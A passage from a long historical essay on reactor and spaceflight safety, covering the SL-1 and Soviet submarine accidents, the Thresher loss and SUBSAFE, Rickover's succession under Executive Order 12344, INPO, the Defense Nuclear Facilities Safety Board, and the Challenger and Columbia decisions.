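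The three men were reconnecting the reactor's control rods after a holiday shutdown. This required lifting the central rod about four inches by hand, but one of them pulled it up about twenty. Raising that rod alone could start the chain reaction in SL-1. The sudden pull raised k so far that the reaction no longer depended on the delayed neutrons that had kept Fermi's first reactor slow. Within milliseconds, power rose to nearly 20,000 megawatts in a reactor that normally produced 3. Steam drove the water above the core against the lid, and the whole vessel jumped nine feet.

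Nobody knows why he pulled the rod so far. The rods had been sticking, and he may have been trying to free one. The Atomic Energy Commission's investigators concluded that the reactor had deteriorated so badly that a prudent operator would have stopped to review it. One organization had designed SL-1, another managed it under contract, and the Army supplied the crews. Rickover would have predicted trouble from this arrangement. But a design rule could have prevented the accident without any change of management. American reactors must now stay shut down even with their most powerful rod fully withdrawn.

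If the Army and the navy had had the same accident rate per reactor-year, a single accident would have had less than a 1 percent chance of happening in the Army's 60 reactor-years rather than the navy's 7,700. This figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the Army's SL-1 accident is the reason people compare the two programs.

The Soviet Union is a better comparison because it built a nuclear submarine fleet larger than America's. In July 1961 a coolant pipe failed on the submarine K-19 in the North Atlantic. The boat had no backup cooling system, so crewmen went into the reactor compartment and built one out of spare pipe. Eight of them died of radiation sickness within three weeks. In May 1968 the molten lead and bismuth that cooled one of K-27's reactors stopped flowing through part of the core, and nine men died. In August 1985 workers refueling K-431 near Vladivostok lifted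 the reactor lid too far, with the control rods attached. The reactor exploded and killed ten people.

Two other Soviet submarine reactors started up out of control in shipyards in the 1960s. That brings the Soviet total to at least five serious reactor accidents in probably around 6,000 reactor-years. If the American accident rate were the same, the chance that all five would have happened to the Soviets is under 2 percent. This is much better evidence that the US Navy was doing something right than the civilian comparison is.

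It is hard to say what made the American nuclear navy safer than the Soviet one. The Soviet navy was trying to catch up, and it sent K-19 to sea with defects that its officers knew about. Most of its nuclear submarines had two reactors, so each of those boats had a second reactor that could fail. It used several reactor designs at once, and many of its sailors were conscripts who left soon after they had learned the job. American designers had more money and could reject poor components.

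The Soviet navy also had a long-serving leader, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded it from 1956 to 1985, almost as long as Rickover ran naval reactors. But Gorshkov had authority over the fleet, while design bureaus and industrial ministries that answered to other people produced the reactors. He could demand that submarines be delivered quickly, but he had far less power than Rickover to hold one back because of a faulty weld.

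### The loss of the Thresher

The worst accident in the American nuclear fleet happened on April 10, 1963, when the submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. It had just spent nine months at the Portsmouth shipyard. At 9:13 a.m. the crew told the Skylark, a rescue ship waiting on the surface, that they were having minor difficulties and were trying to blow, which means forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. About five minutes later the Skylark's crew heard the hull collapse.

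The Navy's court of inquiry thought a seawater pipe in the engine room had probably burst. The Thresher had thousands of silver-brazed joints, in which a thin layer of silver alloy holds two pipes together. The shipyard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound and found about one in seven below standard, but it left most of the others untested. At the Thresher's test depth of 1,300 feet, the water pressure is nearly 40 times atmospheric pressure. A two-inch hole at that depth would let in 6 to 11 metric tons of water a minute.

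In the court's reconstruction, spray from the leak shorted out electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down automatically. A submarine that is slightly too heavy can still climb by pointing its bow upward and driving forward, but the Thresher had lost its main propulsion. Then the ballast system failed because its compressed air cooled as it expanded, and moisture in the air froze on strainers in the pipes. When the Navy tested the system on a sister ship at the dock, ice blocked the airflow within seconds.

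Naval Reactors' own rules may have made the Thresher's situation worse. After an automatic shutdown, operators had to close the valves that fed steam to the turbines, even though the reactor was still hot and could have supplied energy to turn the propeller. The rule protected the reactor, because drawing steam would have cooled its water quickly. Rapid cooling strains the metal and also moves the reactor back toward a self-sustaining chain reaction, since colder water slows neutrons more effectively. Restarting by the normal procedure took several minutes, which was longer than the Thresher had. After the accident, Naval Reactors let crews keep using the remaining heat in an emergency and wrote a faster restart procedure.

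People still disagree about how much the old rules mattered. In Rickover's defense, the joints and the ballast system were outside his authority, and a submarine with a working ballast system might have survived without propulsion. His own part of the ship was better made, with an all-welded boundary around the reactor's coolant. He told Congress that the Navy should blame the loss on its whole approach to designing, building and inspecting ships rather than on one bad joint.

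Bruce Rule, an acoustics analyst who testified to the court of inquiry, later argued that the reactor plant failed first. Seabed microphones had picked up the Thresher's main coolant pumps, which stopped about two minutes before the 9:13 message. Rule thought an electrical fault had stopped them and shut down the reactor. He found no sign of the loud noise that a high-pressure leak would have made in the recordings. James Bryant, a retired submarine captain who found Rule's argument persuasive, sued the Navy for its records. In 2020 a judge ordered the Navy to start releasing them, but they have not settled the question.

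If Rule is right, 129 people died on the Thresher after a failure in the reactor plant, and the navy's record still shows no reactor accident. That would fit how the navy describes its record, because the fuel stayed intact. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that surveys up to 1998 found no sign of leakage from the fuel of either the Thresher or the Scorpion, the submarine lost in 1968. The surveys found a little radioactive cobalt from the cooling systems in the seabed, at less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity. The reactors did their job of containing radioactive material, but a crew also depends on the reactor to get home.

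### SUBSAFE and the Scorpion

In December 1963 the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a certification program for the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it recover from flooding. It does not cover the reactor. A shipyard has to prove with records that each critical part meets its specification. For a seawater valve, the records must show what metal the foundry used, who did the welding and how the valve performed under pressure. If they are missing, the valve does not count as safe even if it looks perfect, and the submarine cannot go to sea without a waiver. Designers also reduced the number of seawater joints exposed to full pressure, let crews close flooding valves remotely and added a powerful emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks.

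SUBSAFE divides authority rather than giving it to a single leader like Rickover. The manager responsible for building a submarine does not set the technical standards, and a separate safety office audits both the manager and the engineers. NASA later studied the arrangement closely.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. At the old rate, it would have lost about 20. This is the usual argument for SUBSAFE, but most of the early losses involved primitive boats, and only three of the 16 came after 1945. Those three were the Thresher, a submarine lost to a battery explosion and fire, and one lost in a collision, which SUBSAFE does not try to prevent. Even at the postwar rate of one loss every six years, the Navy would have been very unlikely to lose none in more than 60 years. Something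 improved, and SUBSAFE is probably part of it. In 2005 the San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died and most of the crew were hurt, but the inner hull held, and the submarine surfaced and returned to Guam.

The Scorpion sank southwest of the Azores on May 22, 1968, with 99 men aboard. The Navy had postponed much of the submarine's safety work to get it back to sea sooner, and had restricted how deep it could dive. The loss can therefore fairly be left out of a test of the SUBSAFE certification system, but the Navy failed in its commitment to that system by putting off work it had itself required. Nobody has established why the Scorpion sank. The theories include an accident with one of its own torpedoes and a battery explosion, and SUBSAFE might not have prevented either.

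### Why the reactors have not failed

One reason for the safety record is that naval reactors are small. Just after a shutdown, radioactive decay in the core still produces about 6 or 7 percent of full power, and the core melts if nothing removes this heat. At Three Mile Island that was around 180 megawatts. In a submarine reactor of the Thresher's generation it was about 5, and the surrounding ocean could absorb it. The fuel is also unusually tough. According to the Department of Energy, the Navy's component standards are stricter than civilian ones because warships have to withstand battle shock and rapid changes in power. But small size isn't enough to explain the record, because K-19's reactors were about as small as the Thresher's and also used pressurized water.

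Rickover's design choices probably mattered more. The Seawolf's liquid-sodium plant ran satisfactorily for almost two years and drove the boat more than 71,000 miles, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, but the Navy still replaced it with a pressurized-water reactor. The Soviet Union built a whole class of fast submarines with liquid-metal reactors even after K-27's accident. The US Navy put one model of pressurized-water reactor into nearly a hundred submarines. A defect found on one was probably present on the others, so one crew's report could protect the whole fleet. The risk was that an undetected defect would also be on every submarine.

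Standardization made feedback more useful, because a program with about a hundred similar reactors gets a steady supply of small problems to learn from. Naval Reactors cuts open used cores and compares their condition with the designers' predictions. Admiral William Houston, the current director, told senators that the Navy might have to restrict its ships without these examinations (Houston, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026). In the shipyards, anything involving radiation that someone could have done better counts as a deficiency, and technicians must stop work that might cause one. The sticking control rods at SL-1 were also a warning, but its operators kept running the reactor.

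Training surely helped, but its effect is nearly impossible to separate from that of other factors. American crews were better trained than Soviet ones, but they also had safer machines. The effect of money is also hard to isolate. A generous budget lets engineers reject a part without wondering whether they can get another. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* lists a request of $2.39 billion for Naval Reactors for fiscal year 2027. That is about $25 million for each reactor in service, excluding the Navy's own spending, though much of the request pays for new designs and buildings.

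Rickover could spend early on problems that others would have left for later. Naval fuel needed zirconium, a metal that resists corrosion and absorbs few neutrons once the hafnium found with it is removed. *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power* (Clare, 2026) recounts that Rickover insisted on developing large-scale production from the start so that later ships would have a reliable supply, although the obvious course was to make just enough for the first reactors. A manager with less control of the money might have bought only enough for the prototype, even if he agreed with Rickover.

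Clare attributes the whole safety record to Rickover's equal concern for safety and performance, and Williams credits his perfectionism. Both are partly right, because the design, the training and the inspections were largely Rickover's work. But Britain and France have run nuclear submarines without him, and neither has had a known meltdown at sea. Britain put an American reactor in its first nuclear submarine and then built its own, while France developed its reactors with much less American help. This is weak evidence, because both fleets are small and Britain started with Rickover's design, but it suggests that a navy can run reactors safely without a similar leader of its own.

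More than half of the American navy's reactor-years came after Rickover retired in 1982, under seven other directors. The absence of accidents since then might suggest that safety didn't depend on his personal vigilance, but it can't show whether his successors kept his standards or relied on the safety margins he left. His reactors were already well designed, and a fleet can run on good machinery for a long time while its crews' habits get worse.

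## Keeping and copying Rickover's system after 1979

Rickover left no obvious successor when he retired in January 1982, and some of his colleagues thought he had made sure of that. Admiral Ralph James, his boss for four years at the Bureau of Ships, could think of at least four officers who might have done the job as well or better. According to Schratz, James said that officers who began to challenge Rickover did not last long in the program. The first commander of the submarine Seawolf said that a successful revolutionary "should be given five years and then shot."

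### Rickover's last years

Rickover liked to join a new submarine's first sea trials and run some of the tests himself. One was the crash back, in which the submarine goes from full speed ahead to full power astern to show that its machinery can take the strain. The engines should stop when the submarine does, but Rickover kept them in reverse until it began to move backward. This is risky because a submarine's rudder and diving planes are shaped for forward motion.

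Thunman (2015), who later ran submarine warfare at the Pentagon, recalled taking part in one of these trials in the early 1970s, on the new submarine Drum. His superiors told him not to let the Drum go backward, after earlier trials had caused trouble. He was a young captain, and Rickover was an admiral with great influence over submariners' careers. Thunman set up a line to the sailor at the steam throttle and threatened him with a court-martial if he ignored an order to shut it. When the Drum started to slip backward, Thunman gave the order, the sailor obeyed, and Rickover said "Chicken!" as he walked past.

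That check worked, but the Navy had left it to a junior officer to outmaneuver Rickover, who was running the test. Thunman does not mention anyone senior telling Rickover to stop. In July 1981 Rickover, then 81, was running the same test on the La Jolla when the crew briefly lost control and the submarine went deeper than intended. The Navy blamed his handling of the test. In his foreword to Duncan's book, Edward Beach compared Rickover to other tyrants who took no account of their failing powers.

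Rickover could still change his mind. Around 1980 Thunman wanted the new Los Angeles-class submarines to carry a long sonar cable that the crew could reel in. Rickover had opposed it because it would slow the submarines by about one knot. Colleagues warned Thunman not to raise the subject, but he flew to Washington and made his case. Rickover agreed at once. Thunman concluded that anyone with a good reason could disagree with Rickover, though he admitted he had seldom tried.

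John Lehman, the new secretary of the Navy, thought Rickover's hold on the service was harming it. Time's *Newest Sub, Oldest Sailor* reported that Lehman was 39 when he recommended that Rickover retire. Rickover was long past retirement age and, as The New York Review of Books explains, needed a presidential waiver every two years to stay. President Reagan let the last one run out. Because Rickover had to leave unless someone acted to keep him, he was much easier to remove than if someone had needed to prove misconduct, though his friends in Congress had made renewal nearly automatic.

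Rickover told Thunman that "Industry got me" and asked him to call every submarine admiral with that message. Thunman refused because he thought it would be disloyal to the Navy. Rickover's fight with General Dynamics over its bills gave him reason to be suspicious, but his age and the La Jolla sea trial were good enough reasons to replace him.

The General Dynamics gifts became public only after Rickover had left. Takis Veliotis, a former executive of the company who had fled to Greece to avoid trial over kickbacks, told reporters and investigators about them in 1984. Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover* describes a Navy report that listed gifts worth $68,703, including 504 chauffeured trips, diamond earrings and a standing request for 30 to 50 pounds of fresh fish at submarine launchings. Rickover had demanded some of the gifts. The company paid a fine of $676,283. Rickover's office required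 written reports on nearly everything but had no one to report on its director.

### Executive Order 12344

Reagan's Executive Order 12344 took effect on February 1, 1982, the day after Rickover left. Its stated purpose was to preserve the program's "basic structure, policies, and practices" (Reagan Library, 1982). Rickover had won most of his powers one fight at a time, and the order gave them to whoever held his job.

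The order keeps a single program in two departments, Energy and the Navy, under one director. The director must be "qualified by reason of technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion". That excludes a general manager or a president's political ally with no knowledge of reactors. It also means nearly every plausible candidate has spent a career inside the program, so a new director is unlikely to question its basic assumptions. The job is open to civilians, but every director since Rickover has been an admiral who had commanded a nuclear submarine.

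The two secretaries appoint the director for eight years, with the president's approval, and can end or extend the term only if they both agree. The secretary of the Navy therefore can't act alone to fire a director who refuses to let a submarine sail. In the 1979 essay that Yang republished, Rickover argued that people who don't feel they will stay in a job indefinitely will neglect its long-term interests while they look for the next one. An eight-year term provides most of that benefit and still gives the government a regular chance to choose someone else.

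The length of the term is not fixed, though. Nothing in the order prevents repeated extensions, so two friendly secretaries could in principle keep another director for thirty years. A term can also end early for reasons unrelated to reactors. Admiral John Richardson left in 2015 to become the Navy's top officer after less than three years as director, while his three immediate predecessors had each served about eight.

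An officer chosen as director is nominated for the rank of full admiral, which Rickover did not reach until 1973. Rank matters because the director has to refuse requests from fleet commanders who are admirals themselves.

In the Energy Department, the director is a deputy assistant secretary and reports through an assistant secretary, but he has direct access to the secretary of energy. In the Navy, he reports directly to the chief of naval operations and also has access to the secretary of the Navy. On paper, this made Rickover's successors stronger than he had been, because two layers of command had separated him from the chief. No official in between can hold up a director's warning the way Groves held up Leo Szilard's petition. The order also gives the director access to everyone who supervises, operates or maintains the reactors, so he can go straight to the people likely to notice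 a problem first.

The director is responsible for a reactor's whole life, from research to disposal. He supervises the laboratories and, under the order, has a say in choosing the people who run the reactors. He also writes and enforces the safety standards, including those that protect the public. The order therefore kept the most questionable part of Rickover's arrangement, in which the office that built the reactors also judged their safety, and it created no outside reviewer.

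A later president could have revoked the order with a signature until October 1984, when Congress passed a sentence keeping its provisions in force "until changed by law" (Justia, 2012). In 1999 Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration inside the Energy Department to run the weapons program and put Naval Reactors in it too. The director got a new title, but the order remained in force (OpenJurist, *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*). On December 18, 2025, Congress moved the 1984 sentence to another part of the US Code without changing its substance (Counsel Stack, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*).

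### Cheating in the nuclear navy

Submarine crews regularly test the water that cools the reactor. The wrong chemistry corrodes the metal, and particles of corroded metal become radioactive when they pass through the core. In 2007 sailors on the submarine Hampton skipped these tests for at least a month and made up the results. A routine examination exposed the false records that September. The Navy removed the captain, punished several of the crew and said that nobody had been in danger.

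In February 2014 the Navy announced a larger problem at its reactor training site near Charleston, South Carolina. Senior enlisted instructors had been sharing the answers to an exam that qualified them to supervise a training reactor. The cheating had gone on since at least 2007. Investigators implicated 78 sailors, and the Navy expelled at least 34 from the nuclear program. The Navy learned of the cheating when a sailor who was offered the answers reported it.

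The inspection that caught the Hampton's crew was part of the system of yearly examinations that Rickover had helped create. The cheating at Charleston is more worrying because the people cheating were teaching new operators, and seven years of inspections had missed it. The program's culture still led at least one sailor to report the others, but dozens had not reported it. Neither case involved a reactor accident, so neither changed the program's safety record.

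### Three Mile Island and the power companies

In May 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, Rickover testified to Congress about why his program had avoided a similar accident. According to Yang, he spent most of the testimony on how he selected and trained people. He also warned against looking for one feature to copy, because in a successful program "each element depends on all the others."

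Three Mile Island had hired operators from Rickover's program, but this had not given the plant his engineers, his simpler designs or his means of spreading a warning. All four operators on duty when the 1979 accident began were veterans of the nuclear navy. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the instruments made it look as if the system had too much water. The operators had learned never to let the system fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated.

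There had been such a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a similar reactor, and its operators made the same mistake. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in about twenty minutes. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but no clear instruction reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

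The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, partly to fix this. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral and the first captain of the Nautilus. INPO collects reports of problems from every plant, circulates the lessons, and accredits training programs. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant watching people work, then rates it.

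INPO cannot order a plant to shut down, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. Chief executives hear one another's ratings at private meetings, and the industry's own insurer uses the ratings to set premiums. Companies also have a strong reason to care whether their competitors are badly run, because another meltdown anywhere could close them all. INPO keeps its detailed findings secret, on the theory that plants will be more candid that way, but this prevents the public from checking how strict it is.

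Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, showed the limits of persuasion. INPO had criticized its management for years without much result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. After the shutdown, INPO wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board of directors. The letter was effective, and the company's chief executive soon retired.

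American plants improved enormously over the next two decades.

| Measure | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible output that plants produced | 56% | 66% | 88% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, median plant | about 7 | about 1 | 0 |
| Total worker radiation dose per reactor, in person-rem | about 790 | about 330 | about 120 |

(Person-rem are the combined radiation doses of everyone who worked at the reactor.) INPO deserves some of the credit, especially for the drop in emergency shutdowns during its first ten years. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also imposed many new requirements after the accident and put its own inspectors at every plant. In the 1990s, competition in electricity markets rewarded plants that ran without interruption, and some weak plants closed. INPO's effect is hard to separate from these other causes because there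 was no group of American plants without INPO for comparison.

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling.

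The signs had been there for years. Rust and boric acid were clogging air filters so fast that workers replaced them every other day instead of every month. In 2000 they photographed rusty deposits running down from the lid, then restarted the reactor without removing all of the deposits. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the commission let it run until mid-February. Its inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision. INPO's visiting teams had also missed the danger.

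Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, and its owner later paid a $28 million penalty for misleading the regulator. In 2004 INPO issued safety culture principles for the whole industry. The plant had been through two decades of INPO inspections and accredited training by then, so a lack of written principles was probably not the cause. Managers had become used to the leaks, and INPO and the regulator accepted too many of their explanations.

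### Admiral Watkins and the weapons plants

The Energy Department's weapons plants were a test of the opposite approach. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush made James Watkins secretary of energy. Watkins, a retired admiral and former chief of naval operations, had once worked on Rickover's staff. Thunman recalls that he and Watkins were the only naval officers at Rickover's retirement dinner. As secretary, Watkins controlled the department's budget request, staff and contracts, and he answered directly to the president. He was closer to being a single empowered manager than Rickover had ever been.

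Watkins acted quickly, announcing a ten-point plan in June 1989, the month of the raid on Rocky Flats. At least 51 percent of the performance fees available to contractors, which had depended mostly on production, would now depend on safety, health and environmental results. He also created an office to clean up contaminated sites and sent inspection groups called Tiger Teams to 35 sites, where they recorded thousands of deficiencies.

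Watkins's effort to restart the K Reactor at Savannah River, in South Carolina, went less well. The reactor made tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in bombs, and had been shut since 1988. His department spent more than a billion dollars on repairs, new procedures and retraining. In December 1991, before the restart, a leak released tritium into the Savannah River, and users downstream stopped drawing water from it. The reactor ran briefly in 1992, but by then the Cold War was over and the government no longer needed it.

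Watkins did make it much harder for the department to deny that its plants were dangerous. But he had four years to deal with a collection of aging reactors, chemical works and laboratories, no two alike, whereas Rickover had spent decades training engineers to oversee one kind of machine. Private contractors ran nearly all of the sites and employed most of the people who understood them, so Watkins's officials often had to rely on the contractors' explanations, a position Rickover had warned students about in 1954. Scientists complained that the Tiger Teams treated trivial and serious faults alike, and that fixing paperwork took money from fixing hazards.

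Old habits could also come back after he left. In August 2011 technicians at Los Alamos placed eight plutonium rods side by side for a photograph. This risked a chain reaction, the same danger the laboratory's scientists had found at Oak Ridge during the war. Most of Los Alamos's criticality safety specialists left within about two years, many of them frustrated that managers ignored their advice. In June 2013 the director halted the main work in the plutonium building, and some of it did not resume for more than three years.

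INPO had far less formal power than Watkins, but its reforms seem to have lasted better. Training standards, inspections by skilled outsiders and the exchange of reports about near misses spread through the power industry without a leader like Rickover, because the companies kept paying for them and the regulator could close a plant that ignored them. Watkins, who came from Rickover's program, led the weapons plants for one presidential term. The plants did not acquire Rickover's technical staff, and nobody could guarantee that the next secretary would share Watkins's priorities.

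### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Watkins's department also had an outside check, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress had created in 1988. Its five members must be experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The president appoints them to staggered five-year terms with the Senate's consent. The first chairman, John Conway, had run the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the committee that had protected Rickover.

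The board can inspect plants, station its own staff at them, demand documents, summon witnesses and review the design of new buildings. It can send the secretary of energy a formal recommendation, which the secretary must publicly accept or reject. If the secretary accepts, he or she must produce a plan for carrying it out. If the danger is immediate or severe, the recommendation also goes to the president. But the board can't fine anyone, withhold a license or shut a plant. In the hypothetical case of the faulty valve, it could tell the public on Thursday night that the reactor was unsafe, but it couldn't stop the reactor from starting on Friday.

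Secretaries have accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations, at least in part, but acting on them can take years. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake followed by a fire in the plutonium building at Los Alamos could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The department agreed to act and reduced the amount of material at risk fairly soon, but it was still working on the building's earthquake protection more than a decade later. A regulator with the power to close the building might have got faster results, although it would also have had to take responsibility for stopping the weapons work inside.

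The board also depends on access that the department is sometimes reluctant to give. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting what its staff and contractors could share with the board. The board objected that the order conflicted with the law. Congress agreed and strengthened the board's right of access in December 2019.

The board has none of these powers over the nuclear navy, because the law that created it excludes every facility and activity covered by Executive Order 12344, the order that preserved Rickover's system. The best argument for this exemption is the navy's record. The navy's engineers know far more about naval reactors than a small board could, and an outside inspector might distract them without finding much.

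The weapons plants' managers once made a similar argument about their own expertise, though their record was much worse. Outside inspectors might well have missed the shared exam answers at Charleston too, but a sailor who didn't trust his superiors could have told them.

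## The space shuttle accidents and research on hierarchy and safety, 1984 to 2021

The space shuttle program had far more outside reviewers than the nuclear navy. Congress created a safety panel to advise NASA after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. A presidential commission investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and congressional auditors and an independent team examined shuttle safety again in 1990 and 1999. These reviewers could criticize the program but could not stop a launch. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

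### Three requests for pictures

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the foam broke through the wing's heat protection. During re-entry, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the aluminum inside.

NASA's engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They asked three times for the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. On the seventh day of the flight, Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, called the military, which began looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then had the search stopped.

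Managers had been asking who wanted the pictures and whether anyone had a "mandatory requirement" for them. The engineers assessing the damage wanted them, but had sent their request through their own engineering office instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers assumed it was not essential. NASA normally required proof that a shuttle was safe, but managers also expected the engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, which was nearly impossible without the pictures.

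The engineers had a mathematical model called Crater, which predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's protective tiles. They discounted the prediction because Crater usually overestimated damage. But its test data came from pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated that this piece was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large. They reported that the strike did not endanger the flight. Their 40-minute briefing was cut to a three-minute item at the meeting of Ham's team, and the uncertainties were left out.

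Secrecy made this worse, because nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the government's imaging systems could do. The managers turned down the pictures without knowing how much they might show.

The pictures might have saved the crew. The board asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had discovered the hole in the first week. The astronauts could have stretched their supplies until February 15, and ground crews working around the clock could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by February 10. The rescue would have needed a nearly perfect countdown and would have exposed a second crew to the same danger from foam. Managers never weighed those risks, because they had decided without any study that nothing could be done about a damaged wing.

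### Schedule and waivers in the same office

The shuttle program controlled its own schedule and budget, set its own technical requirements and decided when to waive them. One office therefore held both delivery authority and technical authority. Warwick, writing in the aviation press, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The program listed 4,222 component failures that could destroy a shuttle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of these waivers had gone ten years without a review. The program manager had a safety staff of one. Other safety engineers worked for NASA's field centers, but the program paid for much of their time and could decide how much to buy. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but mostly listened.

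The program was also under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station in February 2004. Ham was due to manage launch preparations for the next shuttle flight, so she would have had to deal with any delay the foam caused. The board called this a conflict of interest but warned that replacing her and her colleagues would not fix NASA.

The shuttle program concentrated power as Rickover had, but it also shared responsibility in a way he despised. Before each launch, managers from every part of the program signed a certificate that the shuttle was ready. The board thought that this consensus in effect made nobody accountable, which is what Rickover had said about committees.

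The board used Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, the submarine certification program created after the Thresher sank, as examples of a better arrangement, because program managers there could not waive a safety requirement on their own. Naval Reactors also expected written recommendations that other engineers had reviewed, while NASA often relied on presentation slides. If nobody at Naval Reactors disagreed with a proposal, managers there had to look for objections themselves. Since 1996 Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while NASA had no comparable course.

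The board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. In that program, 2.9 percent of launches failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The board credited the checks with reducing engineering errors, but the commercial launches also used different rockets and served different customers, so the checks can't account for the whole gap.

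Naval Reactors was an imperfect model for NASA. It separated reactor safety from the admirals who wanted ships at sea, but it still developed the reactors it judged. It also oversaw about a hundred similar machines that ran for years at a time, while the shuttle was an experimental vehicle that had flown only 113 times. The board could still reasonably borrow what NASA lacked, an engineer with the standing to refuse a waiver.

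### How a flaw becomes normal

Foam had been falling off fuel tanks since the shuttle's early flights, although the design did not allow for it. The same kind of foam that hit Columbia had come off on about one in ten of the flights that NASA could check. In October 2002 a large piece dented part of a booster rocket, but the program gave this loss a lower priority than earlier ones and launched the next shuttle anyway. During Columbia's flight, Ham looked up the reasoning behind that decision and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

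Challenger had a similar history. Each of its booster rockets was made of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings. When it did, engineers analyzed the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it and let the shuttle fly again. The next time they found a damaged ring, they could compare it with the last one, from a flight that had landed safely, instead of with the design, so each successful flight made somewhat worse damage look acceptable.

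In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights, and hot gas got past the first rubber ring in a joint and reached the second. Engineers realized they needed to know how cold affected the rubber, but they put off the tests because Florida seldom got that cold.

A year later the forecast was even colder. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Thirty-four people at three sites took part in the call, but nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The company's managers left the call to talk privately, and one of them was told to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". They voted without the engineers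 and approved the launch. When a NASA official asked if anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Challenger launched the next morning at 36 degrees and broke up after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the decision to launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. She had expected to find misconduct; the official investigation, she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, had made it look as if "amoral, calculating managers" had broken the rules. In the archives, she found that the managers had consistently followed NASA's procedures for deciding which risks were acceptable. She called the process "normalization of deviance": people gradually come to treat a departure from the standard as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. PSNet's *The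 Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, adds that Vaughan blamed the way knowledge stayed inside separate groups that tended toward secrecy.

Her account suggests that even a strong leader may miss the danger. The leader may look for people breaking rules and find everyone following them. The leader's own sense of what is normal also shifts with every successful flight. Davis-Besse's managers got used to leaking boric acid in much the same way. It helps to have someone who keeps comparing the machine with its original requirements and does not need the next launch to happen on time.

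Vaughan's theory does not fully excuse the decision to launch Challenger, because Thiokol's engineers had noticed the danger and warned of it the night before, and managers overruled them. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the Columbia board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the investigation did not independently confirm her theory. NASA had also accepted foam losses for years before her book came out. But its decision to keep flying after the foam strike of October 2002, six years after she described the pattern, is still good evidence for her theory.

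### NASA's independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board told NASA to set up an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority could grant waivers, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA made its chief engineer responsible, and he delegated the work to experts called warrant holders. Each covered either a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, or a technical discipline. They did not report to program managers, and headquarters paid them from a separate fund. A warrant holder and a program manager had equal authority on questions of human safety, and headquarters settled their disputes.

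The scheme resembled Rickover's approach in making one person responsible. The technical authority "acts as an individual, not an organization", according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). At NASA, however, that person could refuse approval but did not have the power to deliver the program. Hale told the magazine that the warrant holders were providing "a serious independent engineering evaluation". Others complained privately about how long the evaluations took.

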